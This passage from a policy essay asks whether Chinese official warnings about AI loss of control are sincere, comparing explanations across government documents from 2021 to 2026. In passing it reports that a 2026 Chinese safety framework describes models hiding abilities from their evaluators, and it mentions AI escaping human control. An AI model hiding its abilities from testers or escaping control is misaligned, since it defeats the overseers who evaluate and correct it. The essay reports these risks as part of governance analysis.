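The language may reflect conviction, meaning that the people who write or approve the texts believe AI could escape control or help someone cause mass deaths. If so, they would warn the Chinese officials and engineers who can act on the danger, and add detail when models show new abilities. They would propose remedies that fit the danger, keep the warnings when these became inconvenient, and at some point accept a delay to a Chinese model.

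Beijing may be using this language to gain influence over the rules, and time to catch up while others debate them. LeidenAsiaCentre (2025), a Dutch research centre, found that China's international AI policy reflects both an ambition to shape global governance and a fear of isolation. Officials with these motives would write for foreigners shortly before or during summits, prefer principles that nobody can object to, and be precise only when the burden falls on others.

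**Domestic control and rivalry between agencies.** An agency that defines a danger can ask for the power to manage it. Regulators competing for authority would write for companies and other ministries, usually after a new product creates a gap in the rules. They would be most precise about what they can inspect, such as content, permissions and registration, and companies would bear the cost.

Drafters may copy phrases from foreign reports, earlier Chinese documents or a leader's speech without much thought. If so, new wording would appear soon after its source and last until the drafters found a newer text to copy. The list of risks might be as detailed as the source's, with remedies that do not match those risks.

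| | Conviction | Seat in rule-making | Control and rivalry | Borrowed wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Chinese officials and developers | Foreign governments | Companies, other ministries | Any |
| Timing | After new evidence of danger | Around summits and talks | After new products or disputes over powers | After the source appears |
| Specificity | Causes with matching remedies | Broad, unless others pay | High on what agencies can inspect | Same as the source |
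| Persistence | Survives inconvenience | Varies with the audience | Lasts once an agency has powers | Lasts until a new source |
| Cost | Delay to Chinese models | Little or none | Companies pay | None |

### The cases compared

The last column gives the explanation that fits each case best. Most cases also fit at least one other.

| Case | Audience | Timing | Specificity on extreme risk | Persistence | Cost to Chinese developers | Best fit |
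|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical Norms, 2021 | Domestic | Months after Gao Wen's paper on AGI | Low | Phrase returned in 2023 and 2026 | None | Borrowed wording |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Foreign | Two weeks before Bletchley | Low | Later texts often omit human control | None | Seat |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Foreign | At a summit | High, under British drafting | No close Chinese equivalent until 2026 | None | Seat |
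| Third Plenum decision, 2024 | Domestic | 20 months after ChatGPT | Low | Similar wording in the 2025 Cybersecurity Law | None directly | Conviction or control |
| TC260's generative AI standard, 2024 | Domestic | While becoming a national standard | High, then removed | Dropped | Could have been high | Control and rivalry |
| TC260's Framework, 2024–2026 | Mainly domestic | Every September; new incidents added | High and rising | Stronger in each version | Low, since it is voluntary | Conviction |
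| CnAISDA, 2025 | Foreign | At the Paris summit | High, but weaker in Chinese | Continues, mostly through events | None | Seat |
| Politburo study session, 2025 | Domestic | After the plenum | Medium, with no danger named | Remedies repeated in 2026 | None directly | Conviction or control |
| World AI Conference texts, 2024–2026 | Foreign | Every July | Low until 2026, then high | Human control absent until 2026 | None | Seat |
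| Rules for AI agents, 2026 | Domestic | After agents spread | Medium, mostly ordinary failures | Mandatory standard due around the end of 2027 | Real once the standard applies | Control |
| Reply to Amodei, 2026 | Foreign | Within days | Low | Xi repeated human control in November | None | Seat |

Some of the most quoted facts do little to show which explanation is right. The demand that AI remain under human control is easy to make, and a worried scientist, a diplomat, a censor or a hurried drafter could each have reason to make it. The growth of risk language after ChatGPT does not help either, because all of them had reason to write about AI once the chatbot came out. Even the Party's priority on development is compatible with real concern, since American companies that warn about AI also race to build it.

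The Framework is the best evidence that the language reflects conviction. TC260 released each version at a domestic event, strengthened the passage on loss of control twice, and in 2026 described models that hide abilities from their evaluators. An official who only wanted to reassure foreigners would have had little reason to tell Chinese companies that their safety tests might be unreliable.

The generative AI standard points the other way, since TC260 dropped biological weapons and deception by AI from a text that companies would have had to take seriously. More generally, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, catastrophic risk has entered Chinese policy through non-binding documents, not binding rules. The drafters may have thought the tests were not ready, which would be a good reason to wait. But TC260 did not list loss of control among the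 priorities of its new AI safety group in March 2026 either.

The Shanghai Declaration of 2024 and the Action Plan of 2025 both omit the phrase "human control". This counts against a crude version of the seat explanation, in which Beijing uses the phrase mainly to win over foreigners worried about AI. In these texts, officials were probably courting developing countries more than Western safety researchers.

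### Objections and replies

Critics of the conviction explanation point to Beijing's conduct. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on American AI policy, argues that the Chinese do not really believe in superintelligence, because otherwise they would not be "so blasé" about an American lead of one to two years. This is a good objection, since a country that expected superintelligence soon would probably do everything it could to build it first or to stop the race.

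But Beijing has not been indifferent to the chip controls that help preserve the American lead, and officials don't need to expect superintelligence to fear that a model could escape a test. The objection is harder to answer on whether Beijing will make sacrifices to reduce these risks. Regulators could add tests for dangerous abilities to China's mandatory registration and testing of models, a system the Carnegie Endowment described as flexible and constantly evolving. They have not announced such tests, and conviction will remain difficult to prove until officials make such sacrifices.

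The seat explanation does not easily account for texts that few foreigners read, such as Weng's article or the Chinese commentaries on the Framework. Colville partly resolves this by citing an official expert commentary on version 2.0, which presented the Framework as a way to "gain international trust" so that Chinese AI could expand abroad. Domestic rules can therefore serve a diplomatic purpose, but this does not explain the Framework's most alarming passages, which do little to promote Chinese models.

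It is also uncertain how much Beijing has gained from the diplomacy. In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had not explicitly endorsed Beijing's vision. Two months later, 29 countries, none of them in the Group of Seven, signed the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization.

Some analysts explain the language almost entirely by political control. According to War on the Rocks, an American publication on defence, Chinese regulators have so far viewed model safety "first and foremost through the lens of regime security". But the CAC could already censor chatbots without mentioning self-replicating AI. Sheehan and Singer suggested a link between political control and sincere concern when they described the Party's fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". Officials who fear any power outside the Party could sincerely fear runaway AI for that reason,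 so the two motives are hard to separate.

Rivalry between agencies affects the wording of rules. Sheehan told Colville that the CAC watered down its 2023 rule on generative AI after other parts of the bureaucracy objected to sacrificing the industry to censorship. But rivalry does not predict very well who talks about loss of control. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Channing Lee of SCSP, an American policy organisation, placed the CAC and the Ministry of State Security on the side of control, and the state planning commission and the industry ministry on the side of speed.

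The agencies do not seem to be using loss of control to gain an advantage in their disputes, because the side that favours control does not appear to mention it more often. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, left it out of his six risks, and the CAC's director put development first when he explained the plenum clause. On the side that favours speed, the industry ministry's think tank added loss of control to its tests, and an official at a planning commission centre praised Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law.

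Borrowing is the easiest explanation to document. TC260 reused Xi's sentences almost unchanged, and the first version of its framework covered much of what scientists had already published. Careless copying would also explain why Version 2.0 kept an old remedy for weapons knowledge that no longer matched its description of the danger.

Borrowed language can still reflect conviction, since people often borrow ideas because they find them convincing. Weng took his account of the danger partly from Nick Bostrom and from a 2016 paper whose first author was Dario Amodei, and then proposed stricter measures than any Chinese regulator has. TC260's drafters also changed what they borrowed, adding missiles and self-awareness and leaving out deception until models had shown it. Borrowing therefore explains where much of the vocabulary came from better than it explains why officials kept it.

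### Whether a state has one belief

Chinese institutions do not necessarily share one view of the danger. LeidenAsiaCentre described Chinese AI policymaking as "highly contested" despite the national government's influence. Lee found a small frontier-risk community around the science ministry, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and some academics, with far less authority than the security and industrial agencies. Xi's view matters most because every institution answers to the same Party leadership, but it is the hardest to establish.

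The same document can have several motives behind it. The Straits Times reported that the CAC's website carried a commentary on version 2.0 in which an expert wrote of AI "breaking loose" and threatening human survival. Colville, commenting on the same version, stressed trust abroad and the expansion of Chinese AI. Both writers may have been right about different drafters. Individuals can also have more than one purpose. Two scientists who contributed to the CAC's content standard had written a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer.

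A more useful question is therefore which people believe in the danger and what they can decide. Many senior scientists and some of TC260's experts appear to believe in it. Diplomats have used the language without committing China to much. The state security ministry fears foreign attackers more than loss of control over AI. Xi has endorsed human control many times, but the record does not show whether he sees the danger as Andrew Yao does.

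### Whether sincerity matters

Once a rule binds companies, its drafters' motives matter less. If the mandatory standard for AI agents takes effect, companies will have to meet it whether the drafters were worried about losing control of AI, angering customers or competing with another ministry. Diplomatic language can also lead to obligations later. TC260 based its Framework on Xi's Initiative, and some standards that implement the Framework are already in force. When officials repeat a warning for foreign audiences, they also make it easier for Chinese scientists to ask what the government is doing about the risk.

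Motives still affect how officials apply a rule. Sheehan told Colville that Chinese regulators "throw a lot down on paper, but then selectively enforce it". Colville gave the example of Hello, a bike-sharing company that planned 70,000 self-driving vehicles by 2027. One of its test cars hit two pedestrians in Hunan, although China already had safety standards for such vehicles. He also warned that provincial governments have often ignored safety rules when Beijing wanted growth.

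On loss of control, outsiders can rely on little except the sincerity of developers and regulators. The CAC tests chatbots for banned content because the rules require it, whatever its staff privately believe. But no published rule yet requires developers to show, before releasing a frontier model, that people can still stop it, so whether they check depends on how seriously they and their regulators take the danger.
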